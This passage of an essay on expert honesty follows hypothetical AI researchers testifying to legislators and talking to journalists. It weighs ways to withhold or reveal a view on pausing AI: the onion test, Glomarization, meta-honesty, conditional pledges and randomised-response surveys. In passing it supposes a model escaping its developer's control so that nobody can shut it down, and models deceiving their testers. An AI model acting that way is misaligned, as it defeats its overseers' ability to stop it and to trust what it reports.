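A public list of which experts want a pause would give employers, funders and campaigners the kind of knowledge the landlord had. But experts have a weaker claim to secrecy than voters do. An expert's opinion is useful because of her knowledge and reasons, which listeners need to examine, while a vote counts the same whatever the reasons for it. John Stuart Mill opposed the secret ballot because he thought voters hold their power in trust for others and should answer for how they use it. Democracies have mostly rejected this argument for voters but accept it for legislators, whose votes they publish. Petra doesn't decide anything at the hearing, but she has taken on a public task. Secrecy is therefore more appropriate for a survey of her profession than for her testimony.

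The demand to declare is least suited to people who have no view of their own. An undecided researcher can honestly say so, but a community that distrusts everyone who hasn't condemned the AI race will probably hear this as evasion. Other people defer to experts they trust. Suppose forty chip designers favour a pause only because three researchers they trust do. If all forty-three declare, a legislator will count forty-three opinions, though only three are independent. The designers would help more by saying whom they trust and admitting that they haven't checked the arguments.

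Outsiders may ask experts what they think and criticise particular cases where silence misleads people. A committee may press its own witness to answer or openly refuse. But nobody is entitled to presume that staff are corrupt because they stay silent.

### Announcing that something is missing

Instead of declaring her view, Petra could tell the committee that she is leaving it out. Messinger and Critch propose a standard for this in *The Onion Test for Personal and Institutional Honesty*. A person or organisation passes the test if, like an onion, they have layers that each hide information without misleading people about what kind of information lies underneath. Someone might tell acquaintances that they usually keep their health private, and tell closer friends that they have gout and diabetes. The friends learn something new, but they already knew there might be health information they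 hadn't been told.

To pass, Petra would say, "I have views on whether AI development should continue, and I'm not going to give them today." A member who later reads her essay in favour of a pause may be surprised by her view, but will already know she had one.

A witness who withholds her view should give a reason if she can do so truthfully and without revealing the view. "Because it would hurt the bill" would reveal it, since a moderate opinion would hardly hurt the bill. "Because I'd like you to judge the bill on its merits" would not, since a witness with any opinion could say it. If she is mainly afraid of looking extreme, she should give no reason, because the true one would reveal her view.

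Simon can tell the journalist that he will discuss consumer protection but not his own estimate of extinction risk, and ask her not to present him as speaking for his colleagues on extinction. A perceptive journalist may guess why. Petra and Simon would both meet the duty not to deceive, because nobody could reasonably take their silence for a complete answer. But they would not yet have told the public what they think, so they would still have to meet the duty of candour in some other way.

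### Refusing every question of the kind

Listeners can learn a lot from a refusal if people with one view refuse more often. Suppose nine in ten supporters of a pause decline to discuss it, but only one in ten opponents do. A listener who initially thought there was a 50% chance that a witness supported a pause should raise that to 90% if she declines. To prevent this inference, a witness has to refuse regardless of what her answer would have been.

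Eliezer Yudkowsky discusses such refusals in *Meta-Honesty*. He calls them "Glomarization", after the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship the CIA used to recover part of a Soviet submarine and whose secrets the agency would neither confirm nor deny. He thinks this can't be a general policy. To be able to hide a fugitive someday without lying or giving himself away, he would have to refuse to say what he did last night on ordinary days too. The same goes for everything else he might need to conceal, so he could hardly answer any question. But the policy works for a narrow class of questions, such as whether a submarine carries nuclear weapons or whether someone wrote an anonymous document.

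The question of whether AI development should stop is narrow enough that Petra could make it a rule never to give her personal opinion of a pause when testifying, and tell every committee so. She would have to follow the rule even when an answer would help her. The rule would fail if she had told last year's committee that a pause was unnecessary, because refusing to answer this year would suggest that she had changed her mind.

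The rule works best when a whole institution adopts it. Simon's colleagues talk freely about their fear of extinction, so he would stand out if he alone refused. If nobody at the organisation gave personal estimates to journalists, they could learn nothing about his view from his refusal.

Experts who always decline to give their view, whatever it is, avoid deceiving people because their refusal reveals nothing about it. For the same reason, refusing can't fulfil a duty to warn, though Petra could still correct another witness's false claim by citing other people.

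### Being honest about when one would not be honest

Yudkowsky would lie to Nazis who asked whether he was hiding Jews in his attic, so he can't promise never to say anything false. He instead proposes meta-honesty, which means being at least as honest as an unusually honest person, and completely honest when asked in which hypothetical circumstances one would lie or mislead. The questions must stay general so that nobody uses them to extract a particular secret. He insists that a lie isn't acceptable just because one would admit to it. People should be willing to defend every exception in public.

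Suppose a member asks Petra whether witnesses who want to go much further than a bill tell the committee so. She could reply, "I might not, if I thought it would lose the bill votes, but I wouldn't tell you anything false about my view." If she would give this answer whatever she thought of a pause, it doesn't reveal her opinion, but the member now knows not to infer much from her silence.

The requirement to defend exceptions in public also counts against her lying. To justify falsely saying that she doesn't favour a pause, she would have to be willing to argue openly that witnesses should lie to legislators about their aims when a useful bill is at stake. Legislators who heard that argument would stop believing such witnesses. Kant's *Perpetual Peace* (1795) proposes a similar test, under which an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its maxim is incompatible with publicity.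 Simon would also fail this test if he feigned alarm to donors who fund him because they think he is alarmed.

Yudkowsky worries that his idea is too subtle, and that people will remember only that lying is sometimes allowed. He also quotes the abstract of a paper on seven experiments with 3,883 participants, which compared lies meant to benefit the listener with leaving information out. Speakers often considered the omission more ethical, but their listeners often preferred the lie. This suggests that an expert with a clear conscience about her silence may misjudge how others will feel about it, though it doesn't show that legislators would like to hear lies about a pause.

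### Giving the estimate or the conditions

Petra could also state part of her view plainly. A commenter on *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* advised people who don't share Soares's certainty to find the position they do have courage in and discuss it as if it were obvious and sensible. The commenter's example was that there is a real threat and society should do more about it.

If Petra gives the committee her estimate of the risk but says nothing about a pause, she meets the duty to warn and stays within her expertise. She must still make clear that she doesn't think the bill is enough. This option doesn't help Simon, because his estimate is what he is hiding.

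He would do better to say what would make him support a pause, for example if a model escaped its developer's control and nobody could shut it down for a week. This would show that he doesn't want a pause now, without revealing how small he thinks the risk is. A legislator would also learn what evidence would change his mind, and his colleagues could hold him to it.

Petra has to choose her conditions more carefully. She could say she would support a pause if the United States and China both joined and inspectors could enforce it. That is nearly her whole view, and would largely answer a member who asked what would be best. But if she said she would support a pause once models began to deceive their testers, the members would assume that this hadn't happened yet. If she believes it has, her statement would mislead them even though it is true.

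### Signing only if others sign

The organisers of the private statement in favour of a ban suggested that hesitant researchers could agree to sign once a certain number of their peers had. This could solve the problem in the earlier example, where nine of ten researchers stayed silent because each was waiting for at least two others to speak first. Each researcher tells a trusted organiser how many others must sign with them, and the organiser publishes the names only when the list satisfies everyone on it. If all ten sign, each is joined by nine others, which is the number the most cautious of them requires, so all ten names can be published together.

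If the list reaches its target, the public learns who holds the view and the signatories have largely met the duty of candour, but otherwise the public may learn nothing. The organisers suggested that people who feared an embarrassing result could ask for it to stay private. This would make the published evidence misleading, because campaigners could circulate ten statements, publish only the two that succeeded, and make support look much stronger than it is. They can avoid this by announcing the target and deadline in advance and reporting the final number of signatures, even if they keep the names secret.

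Petra should also choose a number that the list could plausibly reach. If only 300 people work in her field, insisting on 500 signatures amounts to staying silent. Simon could use the same method for a statement that his organisation exaggerates the danger, because five doubters who come forward together are harder to dismiss than one.

### Answering anonymously

Anonymous surveys let experts disclose their views without exposing themselves. They can also show the public how common each opinion is, which named statements can't do when many people are afraid to sign. Petra and Simon have little excuse for ignoring a well-run survey, since answering takes a few minutes and doesn't require courage.

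In a small group, however, a manager may be able to work out who the only sceptic is. The statistician Stanley Warner proposed a way to protect respondents in 1965, called randomised response. In a common variant, each person secretly tosses a coin, says yes if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. Suppose 65% of a lab's staff answer yes when asked whether they want a pause. If *p* is the true share, then:

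0.65 = 0.5 + 0.5*p*, so *p* = 0.30

About 30% of the staff want a pause, but nobody can tell whether any particular person who answered yes is one of them. The coin tosses add noise, so in this example the survey would need more than four times as many respondents to be as precise as a direct question. Anyone who answers no still reveals their true view, so a survey of whether staff at Simon's organisation feared extinction would also have to make some people answer no at random.

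Answering a survey anonymously partly meets the duty of candour, because it helps the public form an accurate picture of expert opinion. It doesn't meet Petra's duty to the committee as a witness, because the members can't ask her the reasons behind an anonymous percentage. If one of them asks what she thinks, having answered the survey doesn't excuse her from replying.
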